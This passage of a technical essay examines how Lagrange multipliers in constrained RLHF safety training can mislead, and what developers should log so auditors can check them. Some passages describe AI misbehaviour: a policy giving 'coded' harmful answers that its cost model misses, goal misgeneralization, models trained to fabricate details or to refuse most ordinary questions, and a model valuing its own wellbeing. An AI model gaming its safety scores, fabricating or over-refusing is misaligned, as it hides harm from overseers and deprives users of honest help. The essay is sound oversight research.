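Some reward systems for language models also vary the weight on safety from prompt to prompt, but without a cost limit. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, scores each response on several attributes, including helpfulness and safety. A small gating network weights each attribute based on the prompt, and the weights add up to one. For a question about explosives, the weights might be 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, a ratio of 3. For a question about soup, they might be 0.1 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.2.

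The gating network learns its weights from people's choices between responses. The weights estimate what people preferred for a given kind of prompt, in the units of the attribute scores. Unlike λ(s), they do not rise when the model being trained behaves badly, so we can't tell from a high safety weight whether any limit was hard to meet.

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues described in 2024, a language model checks whether simple statements are true of each response, such as that it refuses or sounds judgmental. The method adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a helpfulness reward model. Developers fit the weights before reinforcement learning so that the total ranks good example responses above worse ones.

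These weights only need to be large enough to get the rankings right. If the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer far above the alternatives, the weights against that answer have to be larger, even if the developers' view of the harm is unchanged. If someone doubled all the helpfulness scores, the old weights might no longer produce the right rankings. An auditor would need the helpfulness model and the example responses to interpret the weights.

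### When the mix of prompts changes

Now suppose 10% of the answer-or-refuse assistant's training prompts are risky, again with β = 1 and a limit of 0.02 on average cost. The assistant can answer 20% of the risky prompts, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The multiplier is therefore 2.386, as in the earlier example with a 20% answer rate.

After release, half of the prompts are risky. The policy has not changed, so it still answers 20% of them, and average cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, five times the limit. To keep to the limit, the assistant could answer only 4% of risky requests, which would have required a larger multiplier:

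λ = 1 − ln(0.04 / 0.96) = 4.178

| Share of prompts that are risky | Average cost with λ = 2.386 | Share of risky requests answered by the best policy | Multiplier for that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 73.1% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 40% | 1.405 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 20% | 2.386 |
| 25% | 0.050 | 8% | 3.442 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 4% | 4.178 |

Every row has the same training log, with a settled multiplier of 2.386 and an average cost exactly at the limit. Both numbers are correct for the training prompts. If risky prompts become rarer than they were in training, the assistant refuses more than the limit requires, and users lose helpful answers without any sign of a safety problem.

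With β = 0.1, the two multipliers are much closer (1.139 for 10% risky prompts and 1.318 for 50%), but one policy still answers five times as many risky requests as the other.

With a limit on each prompt, the multipliers would not depend on the mix of prompts. If the assistant could answer any given risky request at most 20% of the time, λ(s) would be 2.386 for risky requests and zero for harmless ones. Average cost would still rise to 0.10 when half the prompts were risky, but the limit on each prompt would still hold. This assumes that the policy and the multiplier network recognise new kinds of risky request.

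The mix can also change within training, as it did between the rounds of Safe RLHF.

### When the policy moves beyond what the cost model knows

A cost model can be accurate on the reference policy's responses but inaccurate on the trained policy's, even if the prompts stay the same. Training can cause this because it increases the share of responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

To see the effect on λ, suppose again that every prompt is the same risky request and the limit on average cost is 0.2. The reference policy refuses 50% of the time, answers plainly 49% of the time and gives the same answer in coded wording 1% of the time. Both answers have a reward of 1 and do equal harm, but the cost model assigns the coded one zero cost.

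| KL coefficient β | Multiplier with an accurate cost model | Multiplier with the flawed cost model | Measured average cost | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.386 | 2.313 | 0.2 | 0.241 |
| 0.1 | 1.139 | 0.528 | 0.2 | 0.998 |

At β = 0.1, the trained assistant gives the coded answer about 80% of the time and almost never refuses. The cost model misjudged about 1% of the reference policy's responses, but it now misjudges about 80% of the trained policy's. The log looks better than it would with an accurate cost model, because the measured cost still meets the limit and the multiplier has fallen by more than half, as if meeting the limit now required giving up less reward. A higher KL coefficient gives some protection, since coded answers were rare under the reference policy.

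The example is a bad case because it assumes that the coded answer is already available to the model and that training fully exploits it. But learned scores do become less accurate on unfamiliar text, as Dai, Chen and colleagues showed experimentally for a reward model. Retraining the cost model on new labels each round, as in Safe RLHF, corrects only the errors that labellers notice.

### When later training changes the model

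Developers often continue to train a model after its safety training. Suppose someone takes the assistant that answers 20% of risky requests and trains it again for helpfulness alone, with a reward of 1 for answering and the cautious model as the new reference policy. The best policy then answers 40.5% of risky requests with β = 1, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. The λ logged in the first run applies only to the model as it was before this retraining.

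If the later training included no risky requests, the formula for the best policy would predict no change in how the assistant handles them. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its behaviour on risky requests could change anyway. Finding out would require measuring cost again after the last stage of training.

### Limits that fail on new data

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested how well safety training transfers to new conditions. They trained simulated robots while varying gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping between 0.3 and 1.7 on the simulator's scale, then tested the robots with more obstacles and with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5.

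Six existing methods, several based on multipliers, had trouble even though the researchers gave them the true physical parameters. Two kept violations low in the new conditions but earned little reward. The other four had highly variable results, with no consistent balance between reward and safety. The training limit was zero, and some methods broke it before the conditions changed, so the test results reflect both poor training and poor transfer. The experiments also used only three random seeds.

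The researchers' own method adds a shield that works while the robot is moving. It estimates the current physics from recent movements, predicts the results of several possible actions and rejects any that would come too close to a hazard, allowing a margin for prediction error. Together with a change to the training objective, the shield gave consistently low violation rates and good rewards in the new conditions. It checked actions in 7% to 29% of steps and increased running time by about 5% to 45%.

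Their bound on the long-run rate of violations is δ + ε × (1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε allows for steps with no safe action. With δ at 0.02 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.118. A shield also makes the log a less reliable guide to the robot's behaviour, because it changes the robot's actions without changing λ.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* reports that limiting the whole distribution of costs made a language model's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF did, including on tests unlike the training data, while helpfulness remained competitive. So a model's safety on new data may depend on what the constraint covers as well as how heavily training weights it.

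### High-confidence limits

A limit can also fail on new data simply because the training sample was unrepresentative by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d

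K depends on the number of samples and the required confidence. After training, the method scores the model's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. If the required confidence is 90%, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%, provided the sample average is approximately normally distributed.

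The pessimistic limit changes the meaning of λ. Suppose each training batch has 64 responses and the final test uses 4,000 prompts. With the researchers' settings, K is about 0.69 at 90% confidence. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be about 3.4 below the written limit. λ therefore measures the tradeoff between reward and cost at a much stricter limit than the written one.

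The standard deviation also makes the weight on harm vary between responses. Differentiating the researchers' formula gives a weight per unit of cost of:

λ × (1 + K × number of standard deviations above the average)

The logged λ is the weight only for a response of average cost. With K at 0.69, a response whose cost is two standard deviations above average has a weight of about 2.4 × λ. Responses more than about 1.45 standard deviations below average have a negative weight, because making them even safer would increase the spread of costs.

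In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a true failure rate of 9.5% would also produce no failures in 30 trials about 5% of the time. Every model passed the final test, so the trials are better evidence that the pessimistic training works than that the test catches unsafe models.

The researchers also ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits on a 3-billion-parameter model. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with the rest tied. It also judged HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%.

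The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it would not protect against the coded answers in the example above. It also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in training. The researchers warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The assistant trained on 10% risky prompts could pass a test on thousands of similar prompts, yet its average cost could be five times the limit if half the prompts were risky.

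### Robust training and recalibration

Developers can prepare for a change in prompts by requiring the model to meet the limit under every mix they consider plausible. If the share of risky prompts could be between 5% and 50%, the limit is hardest to meet at 50%, so the assistant may answer only 4% of risky requests. With the original 10% mix, its average cost would be 0.004. It would then refuse most of the risky requests it could have answered within the limit, to protect against a change that might never happen.

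The logged λ could fall even though the assistant has become much more cautious. If training measures reward on the 10% mix but cost on the 50% mix, a risky prompt counts five times as much in the cost as in the reward. The multiplier that produces a 4% answer rate is then 4.178 / 5, or 0.836, about a third of the original 2.386. To interpret λ, a reader needs to know which prompts the program used for each average.

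Because the mix of prompts does not depend on the policy, this ideal problem still has no duality gap, unlike the problem with uncertain transitions in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*.

The other option is to recalibrate λ on prompts from actual use. This is easiest with a frozen model, as in Chittepu and colleagues' system, because a new λ takes effect without retraining. They warn that their estimate may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, and they call their resampling step a heuristic they have not analysed.

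Resampling the calibration prompts can account for chance variation among them, but not for a kind of prompt they underrepresent. If 10% of 2,000 calibration prompts are risky, the 97.5th percentile of the share of risky prompts across resamples is about 11.3%. The corresponding multiplier in the example is 2.54, well below the 4.178 needed if half the prompts become risky. A new sample of real prompts would reveal the change if the cost model scores them correctly.

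Recalibrating to an average limit can change a user's chance of getting an answer even when their request stays the same. When risky requests rise from 10% to 50% of the total, the fireworks technician's chance falls from 20% to 4%. Someone could also exploit automatic recalibration by flooding the system with harmless requests. If that reduced the share of risky requests to 2%, λ would fall to zero and the assistant would answer 73.1% of them.

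## Measuring the exchange rate from the finished system's behaviour

Even if a logged λ passes every check in the earlier sections, it may describe only the training run. Measuring the finished model's realised exchange rate requires testing the model.

### Why the model may not contain the coefficient

The training program uses λ only to calculate parameter updates. The network doesn't receive λ as an input, except in methods designed to supply it, such as the one by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. After training, only a set of response probabilities remains, and different pairs of λ and β can produce the same set, as the answer-or-refuse example showed.

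*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues more broadly that policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, doesn't require an agent to acquire reward as a goal. Each update uses reward to make the actions that preceded it more likely in similar situations. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, its network is processing trash and bins, so training strengthens the computations that handle them. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and adds on his site, turntrout, that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI".

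Training selects for policies that get high reward, but those policies may not aim at reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks the goal.

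Experiments confirm that this can happen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on procedurally generated video games and then changed the games slightly. In one game, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the far end, often without collecting the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable but acts as if it had a different goal. More varied training levels reduced the problem.

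The same could happen to a harm penalty. Suppose a developer trains the answer-or-refuse assistant with β = 1 and λ = 2.386, and nearly all the harmful requests in training mention explosives. The assistant learns to be cautious when it sees that word, but always answers harmful requests that don't contain it, which make up one prompt in 1,000. This lowers the training objective by 1.61 units on each such prompt but lowers the average by only 0.0016, which would be too small to notice in a noisy log. On those requests, the assistant gives up no helpfulness to avoid harm, whatever λ was.

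*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy that approximately maximises average reward can still fail in this way. Minimising the largest shortfall across situations prevents this, because the 1.61 would then count in full. In grid-world experiments, methods designed to minimise the largest shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that does so.

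### The case that behaviour follows the penalty

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to favour that strategy. He also thinks the comparison with humans is weak evidence, because much more goes on in a human brain than a search for reward.

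Who is right may not matter for the exchange rate on training prompts. With a KL penalty, the shortfall formula given earlier limits how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the best one. For example, if every prompt is the same risky question, β = 1, and the best policy answers 20% of the time, then a policy within 0.01 of the best objective value must answer between about 15% and 26% of the time. Strong optimisation therefore brings behaviour close to the penalised optimum, but the limit is looser when β is small. At β = 0.1, the same shortfall allows answer rates from 5% to 39%.

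The disagreement matters more when the training score is wrong or absent. In those cases, a model that pursued the score would ignore any harm it expected the cost model to miss, while a model with trained habits might stay cautious, or its habits might not apply.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that behaviour follows the score. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models against two reward models of equal accuracy, then asked them about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The Qwen-based reward model scored invented details about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama-based one gave invented details no such bonus on Qwen's initial responses, and later scored them below deflection. Models trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100%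 of cases, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained against the Llama-based one. However, the models trained against the Llama-based one also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Neither reward model scored agreement with a user's wrong suggestion much higher or lower, and the models agreed about as often after training as before. So training changed behaviour only where the reward models rewarded or penalised it. But the models had already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, so the first reward model mostly preserved existing behaviour. All these runs used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.005, so a record of β would not distinguish the models that fabricated from the models that deflected.

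### Training at two nearby limits

The most direct way to check a multiplier is to train the system again with a slightly different cost limit and divide the change in the training objective, including any KL penalty, by the change in average cost. If λ is a shadow price, the result should lie between the two runs' final multipliers.

For the answer-or-refuse assistant with β = 1, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.25 raises the best objective from 0.0073 to 0.1192. The slope is 2.24, which lies between the multipliers at the two limits, 2.39 and 2.10. Real runs also vary with the random seed. The table assumes that the objective has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds and that every run lands exactly on its limit.

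| Cost limits compared | Slope | Multipliers at the two limits | 95% margin of error, one run per limit | Runs per limit for a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.39 and 2.10 | ±2.8 | About 190 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 1.86 | 2.39 and 1.41 | ±0.7 | About 12 |

With one run per limit and the narrow gap, the test could not establish that the slope is positive. Making the gap four times as wide cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 16, but the multipliers then allow a wider range of slopes, so a wrong λ is more likely to pass. Using the same seeds at both limits can also reduce the number of runs needed. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, about 19 pairs would be enough for the narrow gap. But small changes can make reinforcement learning runs diverge, so the correlation may be much lower.

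Runs also miss their limits, and average cost varied widely between seeds in Spoor and colleagues' sweep. Dividing by the gap between measured costs corrects for these misses, but the ratio becomes very unstable when that gap is small.

All this makes the test expensive for a large language model, and it only checks the shadow price on the training prompts. To get closer to the realised exchange rate, testers can have people judge both models' responses to realistic requests. If the stricter model gives 1.5 percentage points fewer harmful responses and completes 3 points fewer legitimate requests, the developer has given up two completed requests for each harmful response avoided. The units are easy to understand, but the rate is an average over the change from one model to the other.

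### Changing the weights at decoding time

Testers can avoid some retraining by adjusting a model's output probabilities as it generates text. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows how to do this for the KL coefficient, β. For each possible response, the method divides the response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model and takes the logarithm of that ratio. It multiplies this log-ratio by a strength γ and adds the result to the logarithm of the reference probability. The totals are then converted back to probabilities that sum to 1. A γ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 gives the model that training with half the β would ideally have produced.

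Running the model at several values of γ and measuring reward and harm does not give the curve needed to check λ, because changing γ strengthens or weakens the reward and the harm penalty together. To vary the harm penalty alone, testers need two models trained from the same reference model, one only for helpfulness and the other only to avoid harm. They can then add the two models' log-ratios, with a weight w on the second.

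In the answer-or-refuse example with β = 1, the helpfulness model answers 73.1% of the time and the harm-avoiding model 26.9%. Combining them gives an answer rate of 26.9% at w = 2, 20% at w = 2.386 and 11.9% at w = 3. If the finished assistant answers 20% of the time, the matching weight is 2.386, the multiplier from training.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested whether such combinations predict what reinforcement learning produces. They trained separate 0.6-billion-parameter models to give correct answers and short answers to mathematics problems, combined them with known weights, and compared the result with models trained on both rewards at once. For three sets of weights, the combination was within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The better single-reward model was off by up to 10 points or 88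 tokens.

The study also mixed helpfulness and harmlessness scores in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. In all three cases, the combination was closer to the model trained on the mixture than the reference model was. This is good evidence that known training weights can predict a trade-off, at least in small models with well-matched training. But the weights were fixed, and the study did not measure how much helpfulness the models gave up per unit of harm.

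Inferring the weights from a model's behaviour is harder than predicting its behaviour from the weights. In a test on calling software tools, Hamidieh and colleagues gave the reward for short reasoning a weight of 0.25, 1, 2.263 or 4. At the three larger weights, the models earned almost all of that reward, so their scores on it were hardly any help in telling a weight of 1 from a weight of 4. Training methods that discard the scale of the reward, such as GRPO, add another unknown. For those methods, the researchers had to increase γ above 1 to match the strength of the trained models.

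The method needs access to token probabilities and runs several models for every token. Its token-by-token calculation only approximates the formula for whole responses. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the method could miss rare failures that do not appear in their calibration samples, and harmful responses may be failures of this kind.

The measured exchange rate also depends on how the system samples its responses. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, while holding its drift from the reference model fixed. Models trained with best-of-four selection in mind offered better trade-offs than ordinary ones only when the system used that kind of selection. The exchange rate measured for Chittepu and colleagues' frozen models would also depend on the sampling method.

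### Asking the model to choose

Testers who have no access to the parameters can ask the model to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted replies. They asked each question in both orders to offset any preference for one letter. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

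P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal means give 50%. To get exchange rates, the researchers varied the quantity N of each good and fitted this curve:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate between two goods is given by the quantities that have equal utility for the model. By this method, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility for GPT-4o as one in Japan, and its own wellbeing had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences formed a cycle, and more than 60% of free-form answers named the model's highest-utility option.

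The logarithm makes the exchange rates sensitive to small errors in b. If a is 0.5 for two goods and their values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about 10. An error of 0.35 in that difference would double the exchange rate.

The question's wording also affects the measured rate. A model asked whether it prefers that people in one country or another be saved may treat the options as two pieces of good news, without assuming that the other group dies. A rerun of the released code with GPT-4o gave a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, which fell to 1.7 when each option also stated that the other group would die.

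*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gave five models similar choices, either with no context or while they were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The exchange rates changed much more: for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, and the rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. A model may therefore rank outcomes fairly consistently even though its exchange rates depend on the context.

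A model's choices about hypothetical outcomes may also be a poor guide to how hard it will work to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the fitting method on seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that good work on a writing task would bring about an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a difference in effort.

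It helps to have models perform the tasks they choose, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) did with 20 models. It still found stable preferences, including one for leisure, that the training objectives do not explain. A forced-choice test can therefore detect preferences that no logged coefficient produced.

A choice test can recover a known value under good conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open model to choose with each of two specified levels of risk aversion, and accurately recovered both levels from choices the model had not seen in training. But the researchers installed the preference directly, and it concerned risk rather than harm. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found, even after allowing for imperfect decision-making, that preferences inferred from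 a model's choices predicted its other choices better than the preferences it was intended to have.

Collecting forced choices takes little compute compared with training, although the study of five contexts collected 122,500 answers per model. To check a training coefficient, the options would have to be responses that the original reward and cost models can score, and those models don't score lives or dollars.

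### Working back from outputs to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a system's behaviour, but many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward of zero for everything, which is always a solution because it makes every policy equally good.

A single choice usually gives only a bound on a weight. *IncentRL* (2026) describes an agent choosing between an action with a reward of 1 and a preference cost of 1.386, and an action with neither. The agent does best to take the first action if the weight on the preference cost is below 0.72, and the second if it is above. An observer who sees the agent take the first action can therefore infer that the weight is no higher than about 0.72, but can't tell whether it is 0 or 0.5.

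Probabilities contain more information than single choices, because a tester can use the formula for the best policy in reverse (see "What a KL coefficient does and does not say about harm"). Suppose the tester has the original reward and cost models and compares two answers with a refusal that scores zero on both:

| Response | Reward | Cost | Log-ratio minus that of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
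| Detailed answer | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Answer with the dangerous details left out | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Each figure in the last column should equal (reward − λ × cost) / β. The two rows differ by 3.2 in that column and by 0.8 in cost, so λ / β is 4. The first row then gives 1 / β = 2, so β is 0.5 and λ is 2. With many responses, a regression would estimate β and λ.

This works because the second answer has the same reward as the first but a much lower cost. If its reward and cost had both been 0.5, its log-ratio would have been −1, and the two rows would have put the same constraint on λ and β. Both λ = 2 with β = 0.5 and λ = 3 with β = 1 would then fit. If the most helpful answers are always the most harmful, no amount of such data can determine λ and β separately.

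*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for policies trained with a bonus for randomness. Many rewards could explain behaviour in one environment, but behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant. For a language model, this is a reason to test prompts where helpfulness and harm do not rise and fall together.

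If the tester has no reward and cost models, the method has to learn a reward as well. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) recovered rewards from language models trained on human feedback, and found that these rewards captured the training objectives but were not unique. *IR³* (2026) trains a reward model to pick out the trained model's response from several by the original model. This recovers the log-ratio, but still leaves more than one possible reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on cases such methods get wrong, which should narrow the set of possible rewards.

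Fitted weights can vary widely from run to run. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned reward weights for a simulated lunar lander from preferences between trajectories. In eight of its runs, the penalty for crashing ranged from 9.8 to 32.9 and the reward for a safe landing from 8.8 to 99.3. The ratio of crash penalty to landing reward also varied, from 0.33 to 1.11, so differences of scale do not explain the variation. All eight sets of weights matched the preferences about equally well, with scores from 0.82 to 0.88. Anyone who reports a single recovered weight should also report how much it can change before the fit gets noticeably worse.

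### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also looked for values in a model's internal activations. *Utility Engineering* trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the activations, and the probes worked better in larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did something similar for choices between tasks in two open models, but cautioned that the preferences may belong to the persona a model adopts. If so, the exchange rate could change with the persona while the parameters stayed the same.

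Other work has found signals closer to reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity encodes how likely the model is to succeed, and *The Value Axis* (2026) finds a direction in the activations that indicates whether the model is on the right track. Both signals reflect how well things are going, but a penalty weight would have to show up as the relative influence of expected help and expected harm on the model's choice.

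No published study appears to have compared a logged Lagrange multiplier with such a representation, or with an exchange rate measured independently from the same model's behaviour. Hamidieh and colleagues come closest to the behavioural comparison, but they used fixed weights that they chose themselves. One could test the relationship directly by training several models at different cost limits, measuring how readily each one answers requests that vary separately in usefulness and danger, and checking whether the measured exchange rates rise with the logged multipliers.

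## What a usable record contains and who could ask for it

Only a model's developer can record how training weighted harm, although outsiders can test the finished model. A good record lets someone else work out whether a logged weight was the rate at which training traded reward for less harm. It can also show how much harm the developer had agreed to accept.

### Limits that other people can check

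Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability because the developer never has to state an acceptable level of harm. A cost limit is a claim about the model that is either true or false, so other people can check, report and dispute it. Relaxing the limit means changing a stated number, whereas a developer who uses a fixed penalty can relax the requirement by lowering the coefficient, which can look like ordinary tuning. For example, a developer might accept a small fairness gap in a classifier to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

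With a penalty coefficient of 2.1, the invented assistant answers only the storage questions, at an average cost of 0.5. With a coefficient of 1.9, it also answers every wiring question, and the average cost triples to 1.5. The change history would show only an adjustment of about 10% to one setting among many. With a constrained method, the developer would have had to raise the cost limit from 0.5 to 1.5 to get the same result.

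One objection Ramirez and colleagues consider is that some quantities have no natural threshold. A phone's memory sets a clear limit on the size of a model, but nothing similar determines how many mildly rude answers are too many. In such cases, a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies, and they accept that a penalty may be better.

The other objections are practical. Fixed penalties fit standard training software and often work well enough after moderate tuning, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A constraint that holds on the training data can also fail in use. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have this problem too, and that constrained training takes little extra computation. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to training time in one of their tests and under 2% in another.

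A developer who has no threshold has a good reason to use a penalty, but should still record the average cost that each coefficient produced and why they preferred one result to the others.

A stated limit is also harder to check when a trained model supplies the cost. Someone without the cost model can't interpret a limit of −3 on Safe RLHF's scale. The developer could also loosen the limit without changing the number, by retraining the cost model or adding harmless prompts. The accountability argument therefore works only if the record also covers the cost model and the prompts.

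### What to record

| Field | What to record | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | λ at every update, its starting value and any cap | Taking a cap, or a value that is still moving, for a price |
| Cost limit | The limit, with a date, a reason and a responsible person for each change | Taking a low λ for indifference to harm |
| Measured results | Average cost and reward, with margins of error | Believing that a model meets the limit when the data cannot settle it |
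| Update rule | The formula and the step size | Taking accumulated overshoot for a price |
| Normalisers | Every rescaling, with its value at each update | Taking λ for the effective weight |
| KL term | β, the estimator, its place in the code, the reference policy and any resets | Assuming that equal values of β penalise drift equally |
| Prompts | The share of each kind, for reward and for cost | Applying λ to a mix of requests it does not fit |
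| Reward and cost models | Versions, units and scores on a fixed set of responses | Comparing multipliers that have different units |
| Runs | Every run started, and how the developer chose the released one | Taking a lucky run for a typical one |
| Later training | Each later stage, with average cost measured again | Explaining the released model by a λ that no longer applies |

The starting value matters even for an adjustable multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues point out that any starting value other than zero is a hand-chosen coefficient, although training can correct it.

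Margins of error matter because training batches are small. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average over a batch of 64 responses has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2. A logged cost of −3.4 is therefore weak evidence that the model meets a limit of −3. Narrowing the margin to ±0.4 takes about 600 responses.

Most of the record takes up little space. Twenty numbers at each of 100,000 updates come to about 16 megabytes. Measuring cost again after later training and keeping old versions of the reward and cost models take much more compute or storage.

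### An invented example

The record below is invented. It describes the answer-or-refuse assistant with β = 0.1, when risky requests make up 10% of the training prompts.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Multiplier | Started at 0; settled near 1.22, then near 1.14 after the limit changed; never reached its cap of 10 |
| Cost limit | 0.01 until step 6,000, then 0.02; the head of product approved the change after complaints about refusals |
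| Measured results | Cost 0.0195 ± 0.0019 and reward 0.62 ± 0.01, on 20,000 responses to new prompts |
| Update rule | Standard, with a step size of 0.1 |
| Normalisers | Program divides the whole update, including the KL term, by 1 + λ |
| KL term | β = 0.1; K1 estimate subtracted from the reward and summed over tokens; no resets of the reference policy |
| Prompts | 10% risky and 90% harmless, for both reward and cost |
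| Reward and cost models | Reward model 7; cost model 4, which gives a harmful answer 1 and anything else 0 |
| Runs | Six, with final λ between 1.09 and 1.18; developer released the one with the highest reward |
| Later training | One round for helpfulness; average cost afterwards 0.031 ± 0.0024 |

When the developer loosened the limit to allow twice as many harmful answers, λ fell by only 7%. Someone who had only the λ curve might have missed the change.

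At the end of safety training, 1.14 was a reasonable estimate of the shadow price, because the multiplier had settled, average cost was close to the limit, and the single normaliser did not change the balance between reward, cost and drift. The margin of error includes costs slightly above the limit of 0.02, so the model may not have met it. The later training matters more to users, because it left the released model with an average cost about 50% above the limit.

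### How an honest-looking log can mislead

A log can mislead even when every entry is accurate and no one intends to deceive. For example, if a developer divides all costs and the cost limit by 10, λ becomes ten times as large but behaviour does not change. The developer could then truthfully report a tenfold increase in the weight on harm.

Adding a constant to the scores can do more damage, because it changes the actual limit. If a new cost model scores every response 0.5 lower, a written limit of 1 allows a cost of 1.5 on the old scale. An auditor can detect both kinds of change by scoring the same stored responses with every version of the cost model, since a change of units alters the spread of the scores and an added constant alters their average.

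A loose limit can make a log look perfect, as it would for the invented assistant with a limit of 6. To judge how strict a limit is, a reader needs the average harm scores of a model that refuses everything, the starting model and a model trained for reward alone. If training a large model again for reward alone is too expensive, the developer can roughly estimate its score by sampling several responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward, much as Chittepu and colleagues did.

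Developers can also mislead readers by choosing among runs. Suppose a developer trains 20 assistants that all have a true average cost of 1.1, above a limit of 1, and measures each with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.91 on average, so the chosen assistant will usually appear to meet the limit. Measuring it again on new prompts would give about 1.1. If the developer listed its runs before seeing any results, readers could see how many it had to choose from.

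The published log may also belong to a different model from the one on sale. The developer can link the log to the model by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, in the log and publishing the same hash with the model.

An auditor can also check the entries against one another. If λ follows the standard update rule but its changes do not match the logged overshoots and step size, something must be missing from the log, such as a change in step size or a correction to the measured costs. A forger could make the numbers agree, so an auditor with enough access should also rerun a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint. The rerun may not match the log exactly because of small differences between computers.

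None of these checks would find harm that the cost model cannot detect, so they do not replace tests of the model's behaviour.

### What developers have published

Safe RLHF is an example of partial disclosure. It reports the cost limit and starting multiplier for each round, the update rule, the step sizes and β, but it plots λ only for the first round. Safe RLHF-V includes a λ curve but gives two conflicting update rules.

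OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5's safety training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so there is no Lagrange multiplier or cost limit to publish. A comparable record would contain both scores for a sample of responses, the zero point of each scale and the versions of the models that assign the scores. For Llama 2, it would contain the safety threshold and the rules for tagging prompts as risky.

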